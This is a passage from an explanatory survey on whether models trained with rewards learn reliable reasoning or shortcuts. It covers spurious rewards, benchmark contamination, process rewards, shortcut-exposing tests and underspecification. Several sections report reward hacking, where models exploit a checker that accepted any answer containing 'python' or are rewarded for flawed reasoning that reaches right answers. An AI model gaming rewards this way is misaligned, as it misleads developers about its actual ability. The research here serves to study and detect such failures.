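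| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to the model's existing habit of writing Python code. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code, and was right in 60.9% of those answers but only 28.0% of the others. After training with random rewards, 95.6% of its answers contained code. Making the model begin each answer with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training. When the researchers rewarded boxed answers only if they contained no Python, the gain disappeared. But rewarding wrong answers without Python still raised accuracy on MATH-500, so code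 doesn't explain the whole gain.

With correct rewards, the model's use of code rose at first and then fell as it got better at solving problems in words. This suggests that the model learned something from correct rewards that it did not learn from the others. On problems from AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Most of the Llama and OLMo models that Shao and colleagues tested gained little from the spurious rewards or got worse.

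Researchers disagree about how random rewards could strengthen an existing habit. Shao and colleagues attribute it to *clipping*, a part of GRPO that limits how far a batch of attempts can move each token's probability. A 20% limit lets a token's probability rise from 0.5 to about 0.6, but from 0.01 to only about 0.012, so clipping could favour what the model already tends to write. Without clipping, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others. Chen and colleagues calculated that the effect is too small to be a useful learning signal. They also found gains from random rewards in some Llama and QwQ models, and suggest that random rewards harm stronger models less because those models produce fewer wrong attempts to reward.

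Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that contamination explains why training with incorrect rewards can raise MATH-500 scores. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither model could do this for any problem on a newer benchmark. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. Wu and colleagues also found that the standard chat format had lowered the model's MATH-500 score before training, so much of the measured gain only reversed that drop.

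*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced the retrieval of memorized answers to the model's middle layers, 18 to 20. Strengthening or weakening particular units could raise or lower the model's score on contaminated questions.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains on synthetic problems, which memorized answers cannot explain. They trained two versions of OLMo 2, one saved slightly later in its original training, on the same attempts with the same random rewards. The later version gained 4.5 points on average from one set of attempts and 13.7 from another, while the earlier one gained 0.6 and 2.9. So the result depends on the model as well as on which attempts earn rewards.

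The runs behind these averages varied widely. In the best of the 16 runs behind the 4.5-point average, the later version rose from 13.5% to 80%. A developer who kept only that run would have made the same mistake as the client who was impressed by Clara. Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%, but without the instruction no run exceeded 23%. The instruction may have prompted useful habits that some of the random rewards then strengthened.

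Gupta and Joshi consider the debate unresolved, partly because the studies used different prompts and models. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Results can also depend on the task. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of logic task. Whatever the explanation, a large gain after training is weak evidence that the rewards improved the model's reasoning, unless the same training with random rewards fails to produce it.

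### Why sound reasoning usually earns more

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that outcome rewards favour sound reasoning even though no one checks it. Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the probability that such an attempt gets the right answer, and β the same probability for flawed reasoning. The average score is pα + (1 − p)β. Before dividing by the standard deviation, the average advantages are:

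- (1 − p)(α − β) for sound attempts
- −p(α − β) for flawed attempts

If sound attempts reach the right answer more often than flawed ones, they have a positive advantage on average, and flawed attempts have a negative one. For example, suppose 30% of attempts are sound, and sound attempts are right 90% of the time while flawed ones are right 25% of the time. The average score is 0.445, so the average advantage is +0.455 for sound attempts and −0.195 for flawed ones. Sound reasoning should therefore become more common, even though 39% of the rewarded attempts are flawed.

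Gupta and Joshi describe a similar result for checkers that make random errors. If the aim is to reward sound reasoning, a right answer from flawed reasoning is a false positive, and a wrong answer from sound reasoning is a false negative. The strength of the learning signal is 1 minus the sum of these two error rates, which equals α − β. In the example it is 0.65, so learning goes in the same direction as with a perfect judge of reasoning, but more slowly.

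Wen and colleagues assume that the group of attempts is large, that its scores are not all equal, and that α, the chance that sound reasoning reaches the right answer, is greater than β, the chance that faulty reasoning does. They acknowledge that the last assumption can fail when a model has a faulty habit that happens to produce right answers. If a shortcut is right on every training question and careful reasoning is occasionally wrong, β exceeds α and training reinforces the shortcut. If both are always right, they earn the same reward.

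The theorem also averages over all flawed reasoning, so a particular flawed method can still spread. In the example, training would reinforce a formula that is wrong in general but gives the right answer to 80% of the training questions, because it would beat the average score of 0.445. The formula would start to become less common only once the average score passed 0.8. A lucky guess cannot spread this way, because guessing again would not reliably give the right answer.

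Gupta and Joshi's survey found across many studies that random errors in the reward mostly slowed learning, while errors that a model could learn to trigger did much more damage. In one experiment it describes, researchers trained models on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted any response containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. Other researchers reversed the rewards for a random 40% of questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% without the reversals, though contamination of that benchmark makes this result harder to interpret.

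### Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen and colleagues tested their theory by comparing a Qwen model with 32 billion weights before and after training with outcome rewards. Earlier researchers had counted how many problems such models solved at least once in many attempts, and found that the original model caught up with the trained one as the number of attempts grew. Some concluded that the training had only made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

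Solving a problem at least once in many attempts is a poor measure of reasoning when the answer is easy to guess. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly at random would have about a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 tries. Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning were right. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead for up to 1,024 attempts on the 2024 and 2025 AIME papers. The benefit was less clear on two other benchmarks and absent on a third that included many physics problems.

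Wen and colleagues used a smaller language model to grade the reasoning in these experiments. They had it grade each attempt several times and checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand. It may still have graded faulty reasoning as sound because the solution was well written.

After 180 steps of one training run, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of its correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning. GRPO can do little about this because once every attempt at a question is correct, all the advantages are zero, and training on that question stops correcting the reasoning even if it is badly flawed.

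In an example from *ContextRL* (2026), a model comparing the forces between two pairs of magnets chose the right option after misdescribing two facing south poles as a north pole facing a south pole. An outcome reward would have reinforced the mistake. Written reasoning can also look sound without contributing to the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) warns that training on answers alone does not ensure that others can verify the reasoning or that the answer depends on it.

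Problems that require a proof are harder to pass with bad reasoning because graders mark the reasoning. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested 11 leading models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and found "substantial limitations" in their ability to write rigorous proofs, although similar models were doing very well in contests that check only final answers.

That result is now mainly of historical interest. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites Google DeepMind's July 2025 announcement that a version of Gemini had officially reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Fifteen months later, Fortnow reported that OpenAI's AI had solved hundreds of open problems and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a computer-checked proof. Models can produce long chains of valid reasoning. But we can't infer from their best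 proofs how often they reason soundly when only the answer counts, or whether rewarding answers alone would have been enough to teach them to do so.

### Rewarding steps and proofs

An alternative is *process supervision*, which rewards the steps of a solution as well as, or instead of, its answer. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes a method in which a large model finds the first mistake in each wrong attempt, and the attempt earns partial credit for the share of its steps that came before the mistake. This scores a solution that goes wrong in its last line more fairly. But every right attempt still earns the full reward, even if it was a lucky guess.

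Partial credit can also be too small to help. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a group of four attempts that score 1, 0, 0.5 and 1. The half-right attempt scores below the group's average of 0.625, so GRPO makes it less likely. If every other attempt had scored 0, GRPO would make it more likely.

Rewarding only the steps causes different problems. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compared several rewards on a very small Qwen model. When only the steps were rewarded, the model often wrote self-contradictory solutions, even though each step looked plausible. The study also tested a reward weighted 90% on the steps and 10% on the answer.

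Developers often train a separate *process reward model* to judge the steps in a solution, and Gupta and Joshi report several weaknesses in such models. About 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of graded solution steps, are wrong. In one experiment, 43% of the apparent improvement from training disappeared when the researchers reworded the solutions, which suggests that the process reward model had been scoring style as well as logic. In another, a small model's accuracy on school-level word problems fell from 71% to 31% when a process reward model supplied the reward.

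Training avoided that collapse when it used the process reward model only on questions where every attempt had failed. An outcome reward provides no signal on those questions, and the process reward model supplies one. This method still doesn't check right answers for faulty reasoning.

Formal proofs allow a much stricter check on steps, since Lean rejects a proof with a gap and the model gets no reward for it. The weak point is still the translation from ordinary language. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that translates a model's answers into Lean and then tries to prove them, and about 15% of the answers it accepts are wrong. Mistakes in formal statements are also common. An audit of five benchmarks of formal problems reported 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

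Even so, training with the translation system worked about as well as training with an answer key. The system tried to prove the most common answer among a model's attempts. Using this check in the reward gave an average score of 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for rewards based on the true answers. The proof verifies the answer rather than the reasoning in each attempt, so an attempt that reaches the proved answer by luck can still earn the reward.

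## Tests designed to make the shortcut fail

A developer who suspects a model of using a particular shortcut can test it on inputs where the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. For example, a model that may be recognizing cows by the grass around them can be tested on a picture of a cow on a beach. Passing such a test is much better evidence of a reliable mechanism than passing an ordinary held-out test.

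A classifier's wrong answers also help show whether it relies on a shortcut. If it repeatedly labels cows on sand "camel" but labels the same cows correctly on grass, it is very likely relying on the sand. Labeling a cow on a beach "teapot" is also an error, but probably not one caused by the sand.

### Overlapping words and altered sums

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test of this kind for *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that models were using three heuristics:

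- Accept the second sentence if all its words appear in the first. This rule wrongly infers "The lawyer thanked the judge" from "The judge thanked the lawyer".
- Accept it if it appears in the first as an unbroken run of words. This rule infers "The pilot laughed" from "The nurse beside the pilot laughed".
- Accept it if it is a complete grammatical unit of the first. This rule infers "The train is late" from "If the train is late, the manager will wait".

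Their test set, HANS, contains many pairs on which these heuristics fail. BERT, one of the best language models of the time, did very poorly on it after training on MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT had probably adopted the heuristics, which work well on the most common kinds of sentence pair.

Another approach changes details of a problem that should make no difference to the method for solving it. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) changes the names and numbers in mathematical word problems. A model that can do the arithmetic should still succeed, while one that has memorized a problem's wording may not.

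The best current models handle changes like these well. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models groups of four closely related questions and tested whether they could answer every question in a group correctly on each of four attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so for 98.3% of the groups on elementary mathematics and symbol-handling.

### A model that predicts orbits but not forces

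In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which made it possible to predict orbits very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law can also be used to calculate things that Kepler's ellipses can't, such as how strongly the sun pulls on a planet.

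In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model trained to predict orbits would learn Newtonian mechanics. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. But a model that had learned only elliptical orbits could have scored just as well, so testing on more orbits would not have shown whether the transformer had learned Newtonian mechanics.

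Vafa and colleagues trained the model further on a new task, predicting the force on a planet, using a small set of examples. A model that already worked with masses and distances should need few examples to learn this, since force is a simple function of them, but the model's predictions were poor. The researchers then ran a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of the model's predictions. One formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three did not include distance.

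To check that the task was possible, they gave a very simple method the same examples, along with the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicted each force from the two most similar training examples, and the program recovered Newton's law from its predictions all five times.

This comparison favours the simple method, which was given the masses directly. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so nobody could work out the force from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues therefore included two known forces from each test orbit in the training data. In principle that is enough, because a force of 8 units at one distance must be 2 units at twice that distance, but the transformer had to infer the missing factor from those two examples.

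A second experiment largely answers this worry. Vafa and colleagues trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses. Both bodies move noticeably, so their paths do reveal their masses. The formula recovered from this model's predictions was still wrong, with force proportional to m₁/eʳ.

The result is less surprising given the training data. The simulated planets did not pull on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. A model that could only fit ellipses would predict these orbits perfectly, and training did not require it to learn more. It would fail to predict forces, or the orbits of planets massive enough to disturb each other.

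The network's design may also matter. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the ordinary transformer did not.

The same study tested models trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When the researchers trained one of these models further to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but produced a board with the right set of legal moves. It seemed to have learned as much about the board as its original task required. Still, a transformer first trained on Othello moves learned to identify which player had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from scratch.

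Vafa and colleagues also tested three large language models, including OpenAI's o3. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without saying that those ten values were forces. Most of the models' force predictions for the other positions were poor. Texts about Newton's law were common in the models' training data, so they probably failed to recognize that the law applied.

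### Do protein models use physics?

AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins, and its accuracy prompted some philosophers to apply the no-miracles argument to AI. Newer *co-folding* models also predict where a small molecule, or *ligand*, will attach to a protein, which is useful for designing drugs. On one benchmark, AlphaFold 3 places about 81% of ligands within 2 ångströms of their true position, compared with 38% for an earlier deep-learning system.

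*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) examines how these models predict where a ligand binds to a protein. A model could take account of the forces between atoms, or it could recognize the type of protein and put the ligand where similar proteins bind theirs. For natural proteins, the two methods usually give the same answer.

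To separate reliable mechanisms from shortcuts, Masters and colleagues altered CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Eleven of CDK2's amino acids touch the ATP, and some hold it in place because their positive charge attracts its negative charge. The researchers replaced all eleven in three ways and used four models to predict the result. They also ran physical simulations to estimate how likely ATP was to stay bound.

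| Change to the eleven amino acids | Probability that ATP is bound in the simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All put ATP in the binding site |
| Replaced with glycine, which is very small | 42% | All kept it there |
| Replaced with phenylalanine, which is bulky | 0% | Two kept it entirely inside; the others stayed biased towards the site |
| Replaced with amino acids of very different size and polarity | 0% | All kept it in the site |

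The glycine test was weak. ATP can still touch the protein's backbone and nothing blocks its way in, so a model that leaves ATP in the site is not clearly wrong. The other two changes provide much stronger evidence. In simulations, ATP never stayed in the altered site, yet the models kept putting it there, sometimes with atoms overlapping in physically impossible ways.

The simulations also cast doubt on one apparent success. In another test, Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which should gradually stop it from binding to its protein. The model Chai-1 moved the glucose out after the first methyl group, which they describe as the expected response. But in their simulations, glucose with one methyl group was still bound 81% of the time, and this fell to 6% with the second. A model that overreacts to every change can appear to have learned physics unless someone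 checks its predictions against what should happen.

The four models had trained on the CDK2 structure, so they might have memorized it. Masters and colleagues therefore repeated the test on MEK1 with a ligand from a structure outside the training data. Three of the models placed the ligand correctly in the unaltered protein and kept it in nearly the same position after every change. The researchers then tested AlphaFold 3 on 285 protein–ligand pairs with each of the three changes. Under each change, it kept more than half of its originally correct placements.

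The likely explanation is that most of the models' input stays the same. Besides the protein's own sequence, most of them use related sequences found by searching databases, along with known structures of similar proteins. Changing eleven amino acids probably doesn't change the search results.

Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, found something similar for the shapes of whole proteins. They replaced up to 70% of the amino acids in 200 proteins with disruptive alternatives. For single-chain proteins, AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the same overall fold with 40% replaced. The predictions of ESMFold, which does not use related sequences, changed much more. This fits the explanation based on the models' inputs, though the two systems also differ in other ways.

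Feldman and colleagues compared each prediction with the same model's prediction for the original protein, so a bigger change was not necessarily more accurate. Their stronger evidence comes from 15 proteins that, according to experiments, can switch to a different fold. They targeted the parts of each protein known to cause the switch, and AlphaFold 3 mostly still predicted the original fold.

Two papers compare models' structure predictions with laboratory measurements. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) reports that AlphaFold 3 and a newer model, Boltz-2, have limited accuracy in predicting how much a single mutation deforms a protein, particularly when the mutation is very disruptive. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* reports that four co-folding models are more accurate the more similar a protein is to their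 training data.

Still, these models rely on more than resemblance. When Masters and colleagues replaced the negatively charged part of ATP with three positively charged groups, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the molecule partly out of the binding site. In *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, Hasyim (2026) sampled the range of shapes that Boltz-2 can generate for a protein, including very rare ones. The model produced physically reasonable shape changes but favoured shapes close to the crystal structures in its training data. Hasyim takes this as evidence of both learned physics and memorization.

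### Sixteen right answers in a row

Whereas the protein tests targeted one suspected shortcut, Kelly and colleagues wrote simple questions that at least one leading model had got wrong, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each question has three variants that change the names, wording or layout but keep the same logic and difficulty. The full exam has 136 of these four-question families.

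The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They could get at least one question right in every family of four. But when a model got credit for a family only if it answered all four questions correctly four times each, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%.

Kelly and colleagues calculated this from six attempts at each question. If c of the six are right, the chance that four attempts chosen at random are all right is C(c, 4)/C(6, 4), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If five are right, the chance is 5/15, or one third. The family's score is the product of these chances for its four questions, so a single wrong answer out of 24 cuts the score from 1 to one third.

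Even rare random errors would greatly lower such a strict score. A model that was right 98% of the time, independently on each attempt, would get 16 in a row only 72% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts, which would give a strict score of about 70% if its errors were independent. It scored 92.4% because its errors were concentrated in a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six attempts, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

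Most of these errors do not look like shortcuts. About 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Only 8% fit the pattern HANS was designed to expose, in which a model responds to something familiar and misses a detail that changes the answer. For instance, some models gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after Kelly and colleagues had changed its key condition. These percentages are approximate because a language model assigned the causes, and a second one agreed in 84% of cases.

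Raising the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high increased its strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and symbol-handling, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. Most of its low-effort failures on the mathematical questions were therefore slips that more reasoning could prevent.

The variants are more useful for finding shortcuts when many models fail the same one. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes on the same variant. It produced 78 failures in 108 attempts, compared with 11 in 324 for the other three questions combined. Something about that variant misled models from different companies. One possible explanation is that they share a shortcut.

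The scores are a poor guide to how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had failed. People also made mistakes, answering the original question in each family correctly 90.8% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. The true figure would probably be higher, since human errors also cluster, but nobody tested people on the variants or on repeated attempts. Inconsistency alone is therefore poor evidence that a model, or a person, is using the wrong rule.

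### When failure has another cause

A model can fail an altered test for reasons unrelated to a shortcut. This was the main issue in a dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper by Apple researchers. They gave language models puzzles that could be made larger, for example by adding disks or blocks. Models trained to reason at length did better than standard ones on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on the largest. The paper concluded that both had the same fundamental limitations.

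*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the tests had not separated reasoning from "typing". It argued that some answers were too long for the models' output limits, that some puzzles had no solution, and that the automatic grading could not account for either problem. The paper's human author credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing.

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Suppose a model follows the correct procedure but gets one move in a thousand wrong. It will solve the puzzle 97% of the time with five disks, which need 31 moves, and 36% of the time with ten disks, which need 1,023. With 15 disks, which need 32,767 moves, it will almost never succeed. Its accuracy falls sharply as disks are added, even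 though it follows the same procedure throughout.

The criticisms differ in strength. A failure on an impossible puzzle is no evidence about the model. An output limit is a real problem for anyone who needs the full list of moves, but it doesn't show that the model would have chosen the wrong ones. Neither criticism applies to a failure on a short, solvable puzzle. The *Comment* suggests accepting answers in other forms, such as a short program that prints the moves. This would help to separate knowing a procedure from carrying it out. The models in the Apple study are now out of date, and newer ones have produced long proofs that a computer has checked step by step.

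In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi routes in Manhattan, then tested them with forced detours.

| Share of turns replaced at random | Valid routes, model trained on shortest paths | Valid routes, model trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
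| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The replacement turns were always legal, and the destination could always still be reached. Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. Their map included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. They concluded that even this model was very far from having learned the real map.

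Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, concluded instead that the random-walk model had an accurate map and used it. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from the model's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they edited this activity to represent a different intersection, the model usually chose the turn that would be right from there.

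The model made errors because it lost track of its location on the map. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity, and on unusual routes the pattern for the correct intersection can become too weak to stand out. The routes used to draw the map were unusual because they typically started 32 moves from the destination, compared with 9 in training. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct pattern after every move, the share of these routes with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

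By the same standard, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of the intersections in the model trained on shortest paths, so its internal map does seem to be poor. Both models made illegal turns after detours, and you couldn't tell from the turns alone which had the better map.

When a model gives directions that include an illegal turn, the remedy depends on the cause. If its map is poor, it needs to learn the streets, but if it loses its place, it may only need training on longer routes. The cause may not matter to someone who only wants directions, because the illegal turn is just as bad either way.

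Experimenters can rule out some other causes of a failure with a control, an altered input on which the shortcut still gives the right answer. If a classifier fails on cows on beaches only because the beach photographs are blurred, it should also fail on blurred photographs of cows on grass. If it gets those right, blur doesn't explain the failures on beaches.

### Shortcuts that nobody thought to test

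With good controls, a test of this kind can show that a model relies on a particular shortcut, but passing it doesn't prove that the model uses no shortcuts, because each test covers only those its designers thought of. HANS covers three heuristics, and a model could avoid all three and still use a fourth. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method has a similar limitation, because researchers must specify in advance the theory a model might have learned.

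The size of the change also matters. The random-walk taxi model seemed perfectly reliable when Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of turns, and its weakness became obvious only when they replaced 75%.

Tests also lose some of their value once developers train on them. A company could add thousands of altered binding sites to a protein model's training data, labelled as sites where nothing binds. The model might then learn about the forces that repel a ligand, or it might learn only that ligands don't bind in a pocket full of phenylalanine. Either way, it would pass the phenylalanine test. To find out which it had learned, someone would have to block the pocket in a way absent from the training data.

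Kelly and colleagues have published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the other 432 private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers. But a model could still learn a shortcut from the public questions that also works on the private ones, since the same people wrote both sets in the same way.

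## Predicting which rule a model has learned when test scores are equal

Designed tests check for a shortcut that somebody already suspects. Experimenters can also train many copies of a model on the same data, changing only random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. If the copies score about the same on a held-out test but differ on shifted data, the training data and the held-out test did not determine which rule a copy would learn. With enough copies, experimenters can look for signs inside a model that predict which rule it will follow.

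### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, *fine-tuned* 100 copies of a single trained BERT, meaning they trained each copy further on a specific task. The task was again to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using the MNLI collection. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

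All 100 copies of the model scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI pairs, and on average two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the pairs. They differed greatly on parts of HANS, a test designed to make word-overlap heuristics fail. On pairs where the second sentence only swaps the subject and object of the first, the worst copy got none right, the best got 66%, and the average was 19%.

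Guessing would have scored 50%, so even the best copy had hardly mastered the difference between subject and object. The copies relied on overlapping words to different degrees, but few if any had stopped doing so. Every copy also got at least 96% of one group of passive sentences wrong, inferring "The senators helped the managers" from "The senators were helped by the managers". Comparing copies would not have revealed this weakness, because they all shared it.

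*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, a 2023 follow-up, describes a further analysis of these models by Juneja and colleagues. In that analysis, the copies that did relatively well on overlap sentences and those that failed occupied separate "basins", or regions of weight settings with low error. The difference was therefore present in the weights, although the MNLI scores did not show it.

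### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its usual name. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data. This matters when those models behave differently on other data, because nothing in the procedure selects for the one its developers want.

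The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns: β, the number of people an infected person infects per day when nearly everyone is still susceptible, and D, the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D. This rate is 0.2 both when β is 0.3 and D is 10 (0.3 − 0.1) and when β is 0.7 and D is 2 (0.7 − 0.5). Both pairs fit the early case counts equally well, but the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be ill at the peak with the first pair and under 5% with the second. When the researchers fitted the model by gradient descent, the pair they got depended on the starting value of D.

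"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" distinguishes underspecification from *structural* failure. Under underspecification, a reliable rule would get an equally good held-out score, but training may return a different rule. In structural failure, the shortcut improves the held-out score. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions that they think are cancerous. The marks carry information from the doctor's examination that may not be visible in the photograph, so a classifier needs to use them to get the best possible score on such photographs. Every trained copy of the classifier should therefore learn the same shortcut.

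Variation between copies is good evidence of underspecification, but we can't conclude much when the copies agree. In the earlier example with cows, camels and no exceptions, a model could score 100% using either shape or background, but a model trained from zero weights relies mainly on the background every time. D'Amour and colleagues call retraining with new random choices a conservative check because it finds only some of the models that would have scored equally well.

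Even so, they found variation in every application they examined. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, whose accuracy on ordinary test pictures averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated pictures the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones. In another experiment, ten copies of a model for detecting eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera missing from their training data than on the standard test.

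Models trained on the same data can also differ in the stereotypes they use. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models were about equally accurate, but the correlation between how strongly a model associated a job with women and the actual share of women in that job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

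Recent models with nearly equal test scores can still perform very differently on other data. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared six training runs of a language model adapted to transcribe speech. Their error rates differed by only 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the collection used in training, but by 8.57 points on recordings from another collection. The run with the lowest error rate on the held-out recordings had the highest on the other collection.

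### Counting or nesting parentheses

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried to predict such differences from inside the models. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 parentheses. Two rules fitted the training data:

- The *counting* rule accepts a string if it has as many opening parentheses as closing ones.
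- The *nesting* rule also requires that, reading from left to right, the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones.

The string "())(" has two opening and two closing parentheses, so the counting rule accepts it. The nesting rule rejects it because the third symbol closes a parenthesis that was never opened, which brings the number of opening parentheses minus closing ones to −1.

Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so a model could classify all of them correctly using either rule. All 270 models scored at least 99% on held-out strings of the same kind. The unfamiliar test consisted of 1,000 strings like "())(", which satisfy only the counting rule. On this test, the models formed three clusters. Some followed the counting rule, some leaned towards the nesting rule, and some accepted any string that began with an opening parenthesis.

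| String | Kind | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-symbol rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Familiar | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| ((() | Familiar | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| )))( | Familiar | Reject | Reject | Reject |
|)( | Unfamiliar | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| ))(( | Unfamiliar | Accept | Reject | Reject |

The first-symbol rule would score only about 75% on familiar strings, because it wrongly accepts about half of those it should reject. Models in the third cluster must therefore have used another method on familiar strings and the first symbol only on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues suggest that these models learned the first-symbol rule early in training and later learned to override it, but only on strings like those in the training data. Many models that ended up counting seemed to pass through a first-symbol stage, which supports this explanation. If it is right,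 examining how a model handles familiar inputs could miss the rule it uses on unfamiliar ones.

The number of layers strongly affected which rule a model learned. No one-layer model learned to nest. Two-layer models usually leaned towards nesting, while three-layer models varied most. Weight decay pushed one-layer and three-layer models towards counting but two-layer models towards nesting. With any weight decay, every one-layer model learned to count. All 18 first-symbol models had one layer and no weight decay. The number of attention heads per layer made no significant difference.

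The results also depended on chance. Li and colleagues trained each design 15 times, once for each combination of five sets of starting weights and three orderings of the data. Changing only the starting weights or only the ordering could shift a model's rejection rate on unfamiliar strings by more than 90 percentage points.

Li and colleagues take the clusters as evidence that models follow one rule or another rather than a blend, but the deeper models fit this interpretation less well. The nesting rule requires a model to reject every unfamiliar string. Only three of the 270 models did, and 28 rejected at least 90%. Of the 180 models with two or three layers, about 130 rejected between 10% and 90%, so "nesting" often describes a tendency rather than a strict rule.

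### Predicting the rule from attention patterns

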